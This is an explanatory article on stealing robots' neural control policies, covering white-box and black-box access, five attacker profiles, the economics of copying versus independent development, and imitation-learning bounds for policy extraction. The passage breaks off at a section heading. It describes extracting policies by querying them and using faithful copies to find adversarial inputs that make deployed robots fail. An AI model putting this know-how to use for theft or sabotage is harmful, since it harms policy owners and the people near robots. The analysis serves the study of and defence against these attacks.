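# Stealing a Robot's Control Policy: How Copies Are Made, What They Are Worth and How They Enable Attacks

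## What a control policy is and what it means to steal one

A robot's control policy is the rule that decides, many times a second, what the robot does next given what it senses. Engineers wrote this rule by hand in older machines, as equations and fixed sequences of movement, but in many newer ones it is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on learned numbers called weights. Developing a good policy takes training expertise, precise simulation and real-world testing, which is why Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz (2024), in *Stealthy Imitation*, count policies as valuable intellectual property. But a policy is a computer file, often inside a product that someone else owns, and the product's behaviour gives some evidence of how the policy works. Somebody who buys, captures or gains access to the robot may therefore obtain the policy without the policy owner's consent, either by copying the file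 or by training a second network to act the same way.

### One cycle of a walking robot

One example is a four-legged robot that patrols a factory using a learned policy, which issues 50 actions a second. The figures in this example come from *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, in which Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy of this kind for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot.

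Each cycle lasts 20 milliseconds. It begins with the state estimator, a program that combines the sensor readings into 48 numbers. Twelve of them describe the body's velocity, its rotation, the direction of gravity relative to the body, and the speed and turn that the operator has ordered. The other 36 are the angles of the twelve leg joints, the speeds of those joints, and the policy's own previous output. From these 48 numbers the network computes twelve new ones, one per joint, each an offset from a default standing posture. A simple formula then turns each offset into a motor torque:

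τ = K(0.2a + q₀ − q) − Dv

Here a is the network's output for the joint, q₀ is the joint's default angle, q is its measured angle and v is its speed. K (60) sets how stiffly the motor pulls towards the target, and D (1.5) sets how strongly it damps the movement. If the network outputs 0.5 for a knee at rest in its default position, the target shifts by 0.1 radian, about six degrees, and the motor applies 6 newton-metres. The leg then moves, which changes the sensor readings, and the next cycle starts.

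Researchers describe this loop in terms from reinforcement learning. The *state*, s, is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including the oil on the floor. The *observation* is what reaches the policy, in this case the 48 numbers, and it can omit part of the state. For example, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Highly Dynamic Skills Transition for Quadruped Jumping Through Constrained Space*, could not directly measure the real robot's travelling speed, so they left it out of the policy's observation and used it only during training. The *action*, a, is the policy's output, and the policy is the function π that maps its input to an action, written a = π(s). Both Zhuang and colleagues and Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, use this notation, with s for whatever the policy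 receives.

An *episode* is one attempt at the task from start to finish. Miller and colleagues ended each episode after 20 seconds (1,000 actions), or sooner if the robot fell or ran off the edge of the terrain. At every step of training, the robot receives a reward r, a number that scores how well it is doing. The *return* of an episode is the sum of these rewards, R = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ. Training algorithms usually discount later rewards by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay, so they maximise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. The return provides a single figure for comparing a stolen copy of a policy with the original.

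### How training produces a policy

In reinforcement learning, a computer finds the weights by trial and error. A robot, usually a simulated one at first, receives rewards and penalties for its actions, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actions that led to higher total reward more likely. Miller and colleagues rewarded their simulated Spot for matching the commanded speed and penalised it for slipping feet, hard landings, abrupt changes of action and high torque. They also varied the friction of the ground, changed the robot's mass by up to 2.5 kilograms and pushed it at random moments, so that the policy would work in the real world, which no simulator matches exactly. Luo and colleagues ran 5,480 simulated robots in parallel to train their policy, which also issues 50 actions a second and lets a robot jump through a narrow frame.

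Learning from demonstrations, or imitation learning, starts from recordings of somebody who can already do the task. A person might steer a robot arm by remote control while a computer logs each observation and the action that followed. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the action from the observation, much as an image classifier is trained to predict a label from a picture, and it needs no reward. Developers often combine imitation with reinforcement learning. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes robots that begin with demonstrations and then improve by reinforcement learning on their own attempts, with people stepping in to correct them. The demonstrator in behavioural cloning can also be a finished policy, so a thief can train a copy on the actions of somebody else's.

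A vision-language-action model (VLA) extends the same idea to far more general tasks. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes its input as images from one or more cameras, a written instruction and the positions of the robot's joints. The model outputs an action or a chunk of several future actions, and it is typically trained on demonstrations from many different tasks. Conventional robot software uses one module to plan the steps of a job and another to pick the next action. A VLA does both, according to *SoK*, a survey of robot security by Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026). A current example is Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada presented in November as Google DeepMind's most capable VLA (*Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). The walking policy can't recognize objects or interpret sentences, so stealing it yields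 only a robot that walks, whereas a stolen VLA might sort parts, fold boxes and follow orders that nobody foresaw when training it.

### Where the policy runs, and what that exposes

A policy that keeps a robot on its feet has to run on the robot. *Physical AI* calculates that at 50 commands a second, a reply that takes 100 milliseconds spans five action intervals, and a stumbling robot cannot wait that long. Luo and colleagues therefore ran their network on the robot's onboard computer, and Miller and colleagues ran theirs as a file on a small NVIDIA computer that exchanges messages with Spot. When a maker sells a robot built this way, the customer gets the weights with it. Only the product's own protections, such as encryption, keep the customer from reading the file, and the customer can run the policy many times without anyone noticing. Anyone who manages to read the file has *white-box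 access*, which means they have the policy's weights and design and can calculate its responses offline. They can also calculate its gradients, which show an attacker how the output would shift if each part of the input changed slightly.

Developers often run large VLAs on a server instead, because networks with billions of weights need more computing power than a robot with a limited battery can easily carry, as *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) explains. In the design in *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026), the robot sends camera images, the instruction and its joint positions over the network, and the server returns a chunk of actions. A customer who can see or choose those inputs and see the outputs, but not the weights, has *black-box access*. The company can log the requests, limit their rate or charge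 for them, but the file can still leak from its own network. Some servers are on the customer's premises. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) considers policies that firms license as an on-site package with hidden weights, and its adversary is a customer who resells the service under another name.

A third arrangement splits the policy between the cloud and the robot. In Google DeepMind's first Gemini Robotics model, a large network runs in the cloud, and a small decoder on the robot turns its output into movements. The large network responds in under 160 milliseconds, and *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports a total delay of about 250 milliseconds. Someone who opened such a robot would get the decoder and perhaps the traffic between the two parts, but not the large network.

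A model's size is becoming a weaker protection. In July 2026 ETV Bharat's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026) reported that the newer model family includes a version that runs on the robot itself. *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) found that one navigation model was almost equally fast on a remote server and on the robot, with average delays of 196 and 204 milliseconds, and that the delay varied less on the robot. Results like these give makers good engineering reasons to ship the weights on the robot.

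Someone watching a robot from across the street has less than black-box access, because they see only its movements. The policy's output may contain more information than the movements show, or differ from them. A VLA can output 32 numbers even though a one-armed robot uses only seven of them, according to *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models*. *Physical AI* notes that speed limits or a safety filter may change an action after the policy outputs it.

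### Weights, functional copies and know-how

Anyone who has a policy's weights and the code to run them has an exact copy of the policy. The file can be small. *Racing a Wheeled Quadruped* (2026) describes a network for the Go2-W, a legged robot on wheels from the Chinese maker Unitree, with 53 inputs, 16 outputs and hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. The network's roughly 194,000 weights take up less than a megabyte at ordinary precision. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for protecting AI systems, calls weights the end product of a developer's entire investment.

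A *functional copy* is a policy that behaves enough like the victim policy (the original) to do its job, whether or not their weights match. *Policy extraction* means making such a copy from the victim policy's observed inputs and outputs, without reading its file. The general recipe for models of every kind, given in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), is to send many queries, each a single input, record the outputs and build a clone from them. This method cannot recover the exact weights because many different files produce identical behaviour, as *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) explains. For example, shuffling the 512 units of one layer while keeping each unit's connections changes the file but not how the robot walks, so querying cannot reveal which version the maker has.

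Extraction also has practical drawbacks. A large policy may be trained on data from many robots and tasks, and *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (2025) questions whether a thief could always gather enough data by running one or a few robots. It adds that the imitation often performs somewhat worse than the original. For these reasons, a thief with the choice would copy the policy file instead.

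The know-how behind the policy is a separate prize: the training code, the reward terms, the recorded data and the simulator. Miller and colleagues show how much can depend on it. They recorded Spot's movements, adjusted eight simulator settings for joint friction and motor limits until the simulated robot moved more like the real one, and retrained. Top speed rose from 3.8 to 5.2 metres per second. Somebody who copied only the resulting weights would have the fast robot, but not the settings, and no ready means of training a successor for a redesigned leg. (In this case the researchers published their training code, so there was nothing to steal.)

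### Five attackers

A claim that somebody can steal a policy means little without a threat model, which specifies the asset, the attacker, the attacker's goal, their access to the system and what they know beforehand. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2025), similarly classifies attacks on AI by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It calls an attack gray-box when the attacker has partial knowledge, such as a network's design but not its weights.

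Small changes in these assumptions lead to very different thefts. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can run the robot in its normal surroundings and see both the states and the actions. Zhuang and colleagues assume that the attacker can send any numbers to the policy and read its outputs, but has no robot to run and doesn't know what the inputs mean or their normal range. The table outlines a typical case for each of five attackers targeting the patrol robot's maker.

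| Attacker | Asset | Goal | Access | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival maker | Functional copy; know-how if it can get it | Put the skill into its own, different robot | Buys robots, runs them and records inputs and actions | Strong in robotics; has its own simulator; lacks the victim's data and rewards |
| Cloner of cheap products | Exact weights and the code to run them | Sell an imitation on near-identical hardware | Buys robots and opens them | Knows the parts well, the training hardly at all |
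| Saboteur | Functional copy that shares the original's faults | Make robots in service fail | Queries one unit of the same model; can alter what the target robots sense | Knows the task and sensors, seldom the network's design |
| State that captures a machine | Weights, and whatever else the machine stores | Reproduce it and find ways to defeat it | Holds the hardware indefinitely, perhaps a single damaged unit; no access to remote servers | Has specialists and laboratories, but no documentation |
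| Insider | Weights, training code, data and simulator | Sell them or take them to a new employer | Legitimate login to company systems | Knows nearly everything |

Attackers can move between rows of the table. If the storage is encrypted, a cloner may use extraction instead, and a rival that hires the insider doesn't need a robot.

It is hard to tell from the security literature how often any of this happens. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) predicts that everyone from amateur hackers to nation-states will want the weights of leading general-purpose models, but reports no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025. Those models mostly stay in data centres, so this is weak evidence about weights shipped inside products. Gong and colleagues classified 96 papers on robot security and privacy. Their table of representative model-level studies covers risks including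 poisoned training data, misleading instructions and doctored camera views, but contains no study of policy theft.

### A copy that scores as well and a copy that acts the same

A thief can use a stolen policy to replicate the product cheaply, run another product, or attack the original. These uses call for different kinds of copy. Jagielski and colleagues, working on image classifiers, distinguished *accuracy extraction*, which aims for a copy that does the task as well as the original, from *fidelity extraction*, which aims for a copy that gives the same answers, including the mistakes. Chen and colleagues applied the distinction to policies, comparing returns (task scores) to measure accuracy and actions to measure fidelity. One measure of accuracy is the return ratio, which is the copy's average return divided by the victim policy's. A ratio of 1.0 means the copy does the task as well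 as the original.

Suppose the patrol robot tends to fall when it turns sharply left on wet steel. An accurate copy may not have this weakness, or may fall on right turns instead, and still reach a return ratio of 1.0. Accuracy is enough for a cloner who wants a cheap replica, and a copy without the fault would be a better product.

A policy reused in another product also needs to be accurate, but on the new body. If a rival's robot has longer legs or different motors, the old policy will usually need some retraining because, as *Physical AI* stresses, the same list of numbers can command physically different movements on two machines. Perfect fidelity to the old robot helps little with retraining, and the know-how may be worth more than the weights.

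The saboteur needs fidelity, because an attack found on the copy is useful only if it also works on the original. Extraction turns black-box access to the original into white-box access to the copy, which the attacker can search at leisure for adversarial examples, inputs altered, often slightly, so that a network gives a wrong output. If the copy has lost the left-turn fault, the attacker will not find it there. Agreement during ordinary walking is not enough either. Jagielski and colleagues observe that this kind of attacker cares about agreement on altered inputs, which may never occur in normal operation and so are missing from the training of a copy based on it. Having the exact weights avoids this problem, since an identical file agrees with the original on every input, at least until the maker sends out an update.

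## What a copied policy saves, and what it does not

For someone who wants a working product, copying a policy pays only if it costs less than developing one independently. The costs of theft are access to the robot or server that runs the policy (A), the work of making the copy (M), adaptation to the thief's own hardware (H) and the expected legal loss (L), which is the probability of getting caught multiplied by the damages and lost sales that would follow. If independent development costs D, copying pays when

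A + M + H + L < D

Most published figures concern D, and many of them come from companies that sell data or robots.

### The price of an hour of data

Policies that handle objects usually learn from demonstrations, and the best-documented price is for demonstrations by remote control, or teleoperation. According to *State of Robotics 2026* (2026), from the Silicon Valley Robotics Center (SVRC), an hour of teleoperation for a standard pick-and-place task cost about $340 in early 2024 and $118 by March 2026, all costs included. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026) gives a much higher estimate of $290 for North America, with a range of $190 to $520, even though it counts only labour. It assumes that operators earn $40 an hour and that a quarter of their recordings are useless. Both sources have a stake in their figures, since SVRC sells such data and *PyRUA-DataFarm* promotes a cheaper method, which looks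 better against a high figure.

In China the same researchers obtained a quote of about 800 yuan ($117) an hour. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, gives 500 to 1,000 yuan, which it describes as order-of-magnitude figures from secondary sources. Such prices may not cover the cost of production. In July 2026, insidecm's *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* estimated that cost for a data factory of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, where each robot needs at least one operator. A busy station yielded about 36 minutes of data a day, but the average robot in the building yielded closer to seven. Including wages and the depreciation of a 308,100-yuan humanoid, an hour of data costs 740 to 890 yuan at the busy station's rate and 3,990 to 4,800 yuan at the average rate. The price of the humanoid comes from a stock-exchange filing by its maker, Leju, but the output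 rates come from press visits and are much less reliable. A rival that has to run its own robots should expect to pay more than one that can buy data at the market price.

Training data is also getting cheaper to make without a human operating the robot. In PyRUA-DataFarm's system, an AI agent rebuilds a recorded scene in a simulator, writes a program that performs the task there and turns the result into realistic video. The first hour of data for a task costs $107 on average, and each further hour costs $81. Policies trained only on this data succeeded in 93 of 100 real-robot trials, compared with 84 for policies trained on teleoperation data. With an unfamiliar tablecloth and coloured light, the scores fell to 87 and 46 respectively. The trials covered only five tabletop tasks on one two-armed robot, so they do not show that the method works for tasks such as wiring a car door.

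Other researchers start from video of people. In *HumanEgo* (2026), a policy trained on half an hour of first-person video succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 65% for one trained on the same amount of teleoperation. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) turned one filmed demonstration into 2,000 simulated ones in two and a half hours, with about a minute of human work. Each such advance lowers D, which reduces how much a thief can save by copying a policy.

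### How many hours a policy needs

Published estimates of the hours needed to train a robot in one skill differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Gasgoo's *Tech Giants Turn to “Crowdsourced Data Collection” to Train Robots* cites unattributed industry estimates of 2,000 to 5,000 hours before a single skill is ready for delivery. Two start-ups, which both have an interest in a low number, report far fewer hours. The American company Generalist reports success rates of 99% on several tasks, such as folding boxes and packing phones, from about one hour of robot data each (Generalist's *GEN-1*). Physical Intelligence says that 1 to 20 hours is enough to adapt its free π0 model to common robots, according to Sacra's *Physical Intelligence open source flywheel*.

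Much of the difference probably comes from the starting point. Generalist and Physical Intelligence tune a base model, a large network already trained on a wide range of tasks. Without that broad training, an earlier version of Generalist's network averaged only 19%.

The base model is the expensive part. Generalist trained GEN-1 on half a million hours of data from people wearing recording devices. The company does not give the cost, but at the survey's Chinese rate for first-person video, 100 to 200 yuan an hour, capture alone would cost $7 million to $15 million. Preparing the footage for training could add $37 million to $51 million, based on the 500 to 700 yuan an hour that one unnamed expert gives in EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026). A rival can buy such data quickly. Yang's *How filming your chores could train the android butlers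 of the future* (CNN, 2026) reports that Micro1, a supplier, receives more than 160,000 hours of household video a month. If only half of that is usable, as another supplier has found with its own video, half a million hours is about six months of Micro1's output. Phone video of chores may be worth less per hour than Generalist's recordings.

Computing costs follow the same pattern. Tuning a free policy for one task typically takes a day on a machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs), according to *RoboChallenge* (2025). At $3 per GPU-hour, the rental rate in PyRUA-DataFarm's cost model, that is $576. Large models cost far more. The developers of Cosmos Predict 2.5, a model that generates video for robot training, used 4,096 GPUs, which would cost about $295,000 a day at the same rate. In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026)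 infer from the number of GPUs that most robot developers will use public models of this kind.

Engineering and field testing are harder to price. Tech Times' *The Data Drought* (2026) puts the data budget for one company's pilot project at $50,000 to $150,000, for 300 to 1,200 demonstrations. At the hourly price of $118 that the article takes from SVRC, 1,200 demonstrations would take 200 hours and cost only $23,600, even if each lasted ten minutes. Either most of the budget pays for something other than recording, or the hourly price holds only under very good conditions. Testing also takes a lot of labour. For *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) hired up to 30 full-time operators for a 41-day study of eight AI systems on real robots.

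Robots can learn to walk without demonstrations. The humanoid maker Figure says it gathered years of simulated practice in a few hours, and nearly every humanoid company now teaches walking this way, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*. Somebody who steals a walking policy therefore saves little on data or computing. They mainly save the time engineers spend tuning the simulator and the rewards, and testing on real floors to find the simulation's errors.

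### A worked example

Suppose a company sells a humanoid that packs phones into cases, and both a cloner and a rival maker want the skill. The cloner builds robots nearly identical to the company's, while the rival's robot has different arms and cameras.

Independent development takes 2,000 hours of data at $118 an hour ($236,000) and $100,000 of field testing, enough for 2,500 hours of work at $40 an hour. Getting access requires buying one robot for $45,000, roughly the average price in Leju's filing. The remaining inputs are unsourced assumptions. Extracting the policy file from a modestly protected computer costs $50,000. The cloner spends $10,000 checking that the copy works on its own machines. The rival has to record half the demonstrations again on its own robot ($118,000) and repeat the whole field test ($100,000).

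| Term | Cloner, same body | Rival, different body |
|---|---|---|
| Access (A) | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| Making the copy (M) | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Adaptation (H) | $10,000 | $218,000 |
| Cost of theft before legal loss | $105,000 | $313,000 |
| Independent development (D) | $336,000 | $336,000 |
| Expected legal loss (L) that would cancel the saving | $231,000 | $23,000 |

Whether the theft pays depends on the expected legal cost. Copying saves the cloner $231,000, so if getting caught would cost $1 million, the theft pays as long as the probability of getting caught is below 23%. A cloner in a country where the maker cannot realistically sue would go ahead, but one that sells openly in the maker's home market might not. The maker can also remove the saving without a lawsuit by using encryption that raises the cost of extraction (the second row) by more than $231,000.

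Whether theft saves a rival money depends mainly on how much adaptation the copied policy needs. With the same $1 million at stake, a 2.3% chance of getting caught is enough to make the theft unprofitable on average. Access and extraction cost $95,000, so the copy must replace at least 40% of the demonstrations the rival would otherwise need before it saves any money. That threshold drops below 7% for 5,000 hours of data at $290 an hour and rises to 59% for 2,000 hours of machine-generated data at $81 an hour. A rival therefore has most reason to steal skills that need many human demonstrations and that simulators handle badly, such as work with cloth or cables.

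### Free policies as a substitute

Independent development costs less if a free policy can do the job. Anyone can download a general policy such as OpenVLA, Microsoft's CogACT, π0, its successor π0.5, or NVIDIA's GR00T. Some free controllers are made for particular robots, such as ZeyuLing's *Motius HumanoidGPT G1* for the Unitree G1 humanoid. Suppose that 20 hours of data at $118 are enough to tune one of the general policies for packing phones. With a day of training and the same field test, independent development would cost about $103,000 instead of $336,000.

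The cloner's theft, at $105,000, then saves nothing, even if it never faces legal consequences. If the cloner was buying the robot anyway to copy its body, the theft costs only $60,000 and still saves money. The rival has no reason to steal, because it would spend $95,000 on a policy that it would still have to tune and test, when it could tune and test a free one. So whether theft makes economic sense depends heavily on how much worse free policies are than proprietary ones.

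Downloadable policies can be very good at simple tasks after tuning. Nguyen and colleagues gave five of them the same 100 demonstrations for each task and ran 25 trials per task. The best policy averaged 93.6% success on a two-armed robot, 84% on a Franka research arm and 82.4% on a cheap hobby arm. But on the Unitree G1, no policy completed any of the five tasks even once. In separate trials without tuning, on tasks that local operators made up, no system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category of task.

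Scores also depend heavily on the test. π0.5, which scored the 93.6%, got only 12.7% on eleven tasks in the RoboChallenge trials, where *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports 33.6% for its own model. On a wider set of tasks from the same organisers, *A1* (2026) describes a fully open policy that came sixth overall with 29%.

The strongest evidence for a proprietary lead comes from Generalist, which reports, besides the 99% success rates, that GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with roughly 34 for π0 on an identical box. A factory would care about speed and also about reliability, because a robot that fails 6% of the time needs a person standing next to it, while one that fails 1% of the time may not. However, Generalist chose the tasks, ran the trials and compared GEN-1 mostly with its own earlier model. Nguyen and colleagues tested no proprietary robot policy. Without a shared test, the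 size of the gap is uncertain. It looks small for simple tabletop work on common arms but could well be large where customers need speed and near-perfect reliability.

Some of the lead that proprietary models hold is also available by paying for access. Nguyen and colleagues tested three general-purpose AI models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, as robot controllers. In 901 direct comparisons with the downloadable policies, the general-purpose models got further with the task in 394, the robot policies got further in 265, and the rest were ties. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) finds that general-purpose models with public weights are now competitive at controlling robots as well. All of these general-purpose models can be obtained without opening a robot.

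Physical Intelligence, which released π0 for free, says that a company that wants to solve a real problem with a robot still has to write its own controllers, build data pipelines and train its own models, and that no widely known recipe works. Physical Intelligence hopes to sell a remedy, but the G1 results also give reason not to rely too heavily on free downloads. The developer of a finished skill in a shipped product has already done this development work, and the cloner benefits from it.

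Licences are a weaker objection. A licence that forbids commercial use can keep an honest company from building on a free policy, but it would hardly stop somebody willing to steal a policy. Ignoring a licence is easier than extracting a file from a locked computer.

A free policy is also a poor substitute for a stolen one when the aim is sabotage, because the saboteur wants to know how one particular robot fails. Attackers can sometimes practise on a public model, though.

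### One policy, one body

A policy can be closely tied to one robot body, as the free G1 controller is. It takes measurements 50 times a second and returns commands for 29 joints, which the user has to apply in the right order and with the motor settings that come with the file. It would need retraining to work on a robot with 23 joints. It should run unchanged on another G1, and a cloner likewise runs the copied policy on the same model of robot. Mass production helps the cloner, since a maker that ships thousands of robots has to make one policy work on all of them despite small differences in motors and weight.

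A policy's performance on a new robot is hard to predict. In Nguyen and colleagues' trials, GR00T N1.7 ranked first on the hobby arm with 82.4% but reached only 42.4% on the Franka. Agreement between the rankings on different robots, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.24, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement. The tasks also differed between robots, so the change of robot explains only part of the disagreement. Still, a rival can't assume that the policy that does best on the victim's robot will also do best on the rival's.

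Base models are an important exception. GEN-1's base model was trained on data from people, not robots, so each hour of tuning taught it both a new task and a new body. Such a base model would be worth far more to a rival than any finished skill, because H shrinks to a few hours of data per task plus testing, while D includes the tens of millions of dollars of data estimated above. Theft would then be profitable even with a substantial risk of a lawsuit. The owner's main protection is that the base model is hard to access, and this protection weakens if the model ships inside the robot.

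### How fast a copy ages

A stolen policy can soon become outdated because the field moves quickly. Someone who copied Generalist's November 2025 model would have had a policy that averaged 64% success on tasks where its successor, GEN-1, reached 99% five months later. GEN-1.5 has since overtaken GEN-1 and learns new tasks from demonstrations of 3 to 12 seconds, according to Humanoid Guide's *GEN-1.5*. The π series has also improved quickly. Fusheng-ji's *From π0 to π0.7* dates π0 to October 2024 and π0.7 to April 2026. On an August 2026 leaderboard for following instructions, reproduced in *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026), π0 scored 0.368, π0.5 scored 0.746 and the leader scored 0.817.

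According to Sacra, Physical Intelligence released π0's weights because it wants other people's tuning runs, task data and new robot bodies to feed back into its core model. If so, the company presumably expects to earn more from the data and the next version than from keeping π0 secret.

The owner's advantage could grow once its robots are at work, since each one can collect data that a thief doesn't get. This is mostly a forecast for now, because very few AI-controlled robots do real work and the data they collect tends to be repetitive, as Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* points out.

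Ageing also matters less for a narrow skill than for a general model. A copy that packs phones reliably today will pack the same phones as reliably next year, and a cloner who competes on price doesn't need the best packer on the market. The thief may not have to start again when the owner updates the policy. The attack by Zhuang and colleagues begins by estimating the range of inputs the victim policy normally receives, and they note that this estimate stays valid if the update doesn't change the conditions the policy was trained for. A second theft can then take fewer queries than the first.

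## What theory says about copying a policy and exploiting the copy

The worked example assumed that the thief could read the policy file. A thief who cannot must use policy extraction, and the effort this takes depends on how much of the robot's behaviour the thief must observe to make a usable copy. Imitation learning theory partly answers how much is enough, mostly by setting limits on how badly a copy can perform.

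### A definition of successful extraction

Chen and colleagues define success with two numbers. Take any sequence of states s₁, …, s_T. The victim policy responds with actions a₁*, …, a_T* and the copy with a₁, …, a_T. The theft is a (δ, ξ)-extraction if, for every such sequence,

|E[Σ r(sᵢ, aᵢ*)] − E[Σ r(sᵢ, aᵢ)]| ≤ δ

E[d({a₁*, …, a_T*}, {a₁, …, a_T})] ≤ ξ

E is the average over any randomness, r is the reward, and d measures the distance between the two policies' action distributions. The number δ limits the loss of accuracy, and ξ limits the loss of fidelity. If the patrol robot earns up to one point per action, the copy can fall up to 50 points short over 1,000 actions when δ = 50.

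Their theorem reduces extraction to imitation learning. An attacker whose algorithm imitates the victim policy to within a distance ε can carry out a (δ, ξ)-extraction if three conditions hold. First, the copy must come from the same family of policies as the original. Chen and colleagues take this to mean the same training algorithm, so their attack starts by identifying that algorithm. Second, ε must be no larger than ξ. (The paper prints this inequality reversed, but the proof works only if ε ≤ ξ.) Third, the largest reward obtainable on t actions must be less than δ, where t is the number of actions on which the two policies are expected to differ.

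The proof relies on the fact that the policies earn the same reward when they choose the same action in the same state, so only the t disagreements can make their scores differ. If t is 30 and each action earns between zero and one point, the scores differ by at most 30. Rewards must never be negative for this step to hold, because a penalty, such as Spot's for slipping feet, can make the gap on one action larger than the largest reward.

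The theorem justifies using imitation learning for theft, but it assumes an algorithm that imitates the victim policy on every possible sequence of states, and finding one is the hard part. A more serious problem is that the proof compares both policies on the same states. Suppose the copy moves one knee wrongly at step 300. The body tilts, and at step 301 the copy receives an observation that the victim policy would not have produced. The two robots are now in different states, so their rewards no longer cancel, even when both policies would react identically. The theorem's δ therefore does not measure the difference in return between two robots walking across a factory.

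### How small errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors of this kind compound, and that the bound on the extra penalty they cause grows with the square of the episode's length. To see why, suppose that each step carries a penalty between 0 (everything is fine) and 1 (complete failure). Let ε be the probability per step that the copy chooses a different action from the victim policy, measured on the states the victim policy visits. The probability of at least one mistake in T steps is at most Tε. In the worst case, a mistake ruins the whole episode, for a total penalty of T. The copy's expected extra penalty is therefore at most T × Tε, or T²ε.

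The patrol robot takes 1,000 actions in 20 seconds. If its copy errs once in a thousand steps, the bound on the extra cost is 1,000² × 0.001 = 1,000. This bound is uninformative because no episode can have a cost above 1,000. For the bound to guarantee an extra cost of no more than 50, the copy would have to err at most once in 20,000 steps.

Some problems are about this bad. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training it sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees its own last prediction, so a mistake carries over. With the same error rate and length as the patrol robot, the paper's formula gives an expected 284 mistakes, compared with one if mistakes did not carry over.

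An attacker who can ask the victim policy for advice may do much better. In DAgger, the method that Ross and colleagues propose, the attacker runs the copy, records the states it reaches, asks what the victim policy would have done in each, adds the answers to the training data and retrains. After enough rounds, the data includes the situations that the copy's own mistakes lead to. The extra cost is then at most about

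uTε

where ε is now the error rate on the states that the copy visits, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the episode if the victim policy takes over immediately afterwards. The proof hands control to the copy one step at a time. Each handover adds at most u times the probability of a mistake at that step, and there are T of them. With u = 5 and ε = 0.001, the bound is about 5. If the original earns all 1,000 points, the copy's return ratio is at least about 0.995.

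The two results are not directly comparable, because ε is measured on different states in each. A copy that errs once in a thousand steps on the states the original visits may err far more often on the states it reaches itself. The value of u is also an assumption. If one wrong action can topple the robot early in the episode, u is close to 1,000 and the advantage disappears. A wrong action lasts only 20 milliseconds, and a policy trained with random pushes can probably recover from most wrong actions, but u depends on the worst mistake rather than the typical one.

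The guarantee can also require a lot of data. With a fixed number of recorded episodes per round, it needs on the order of u²T² rounds, or 25 million here. At one 20-second episode per round, that is about 16 years of walking. This estimate ignores constants, and Ross and colleagues say that a finer analysis may lower it.

An attacker can use DAgger if they can send any observation to a policy on a server, as some customers can, or feed inputs to the robot's computer, as some owners can. The attacker in Chen and colleagues' threat model can't use it because they only watch the robot operate in its normal surroundings.

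### When recordings are enough

Cloning from recordings does not always incur the T² penalty. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analyse cloning with the logarithmic loss, which many developers already use. Instead of counting the steps on which the copy is wrong, this loss penalises the copy according to how little probability it gave to the action that the victim policy took. Suppose the thief has n recorded episodes of a victim policy that does not randomise, and that an episode's return is between 0 and R. With probability at least 1 − p, the copy's return falls short by at most

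8R ln(2|Π|/p) / n

where |Π| is the number of different policies that the copy's network could represent. The older analysis has an additional factor of T. Foster and colleagues remove it by considering whole episodes. Until their first disagreement, the two policies pass through the same states, so the probability that they disagree at some point in an episode is the same whichever of them controls the robot. Longer episodes give the copy more chances to err, but they also give the thief more data for ruling out bad copies.

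The result requires that the thief's network can represent the victim policy exactly. It also loses its advantage if the policy uses separate weights for every time step, but robot policies normally use one network throughout. Under these conditions, querying the victim policy does not help in general. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with only two states and two actions in which no method can improve on a shortfall of order T/n, even if it can query the victim policy and knows the physics. They add that queries may still help in practice, for example when the thief's network cannot represent the victim policy.

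A victim policy that randomises its actions can be harder to copy. The copy's shortfall may then shrink in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, so making it ten times smaller takes 100 times as many episodes. An owner who added noise to slow copying in this way would also make the robot worse, because only noise that affects the expected reward causes the slower rate.

The formula is much more useful for showing how error scales than for predicting how many recordings a thief needs. The Go2-W network described earlier has 194,000 weights. If every setting of those weights at 32-bit precision counts as a separate policy, ln|Π| is about 4.3 million. The bound then exceeds the maximum return until the thief has recorded about 34 million episodes, or 22 years of 20-second walks. Real extraction could take far less data, but the formula gives no estimate of how much less.

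### Why continuous actions are harder

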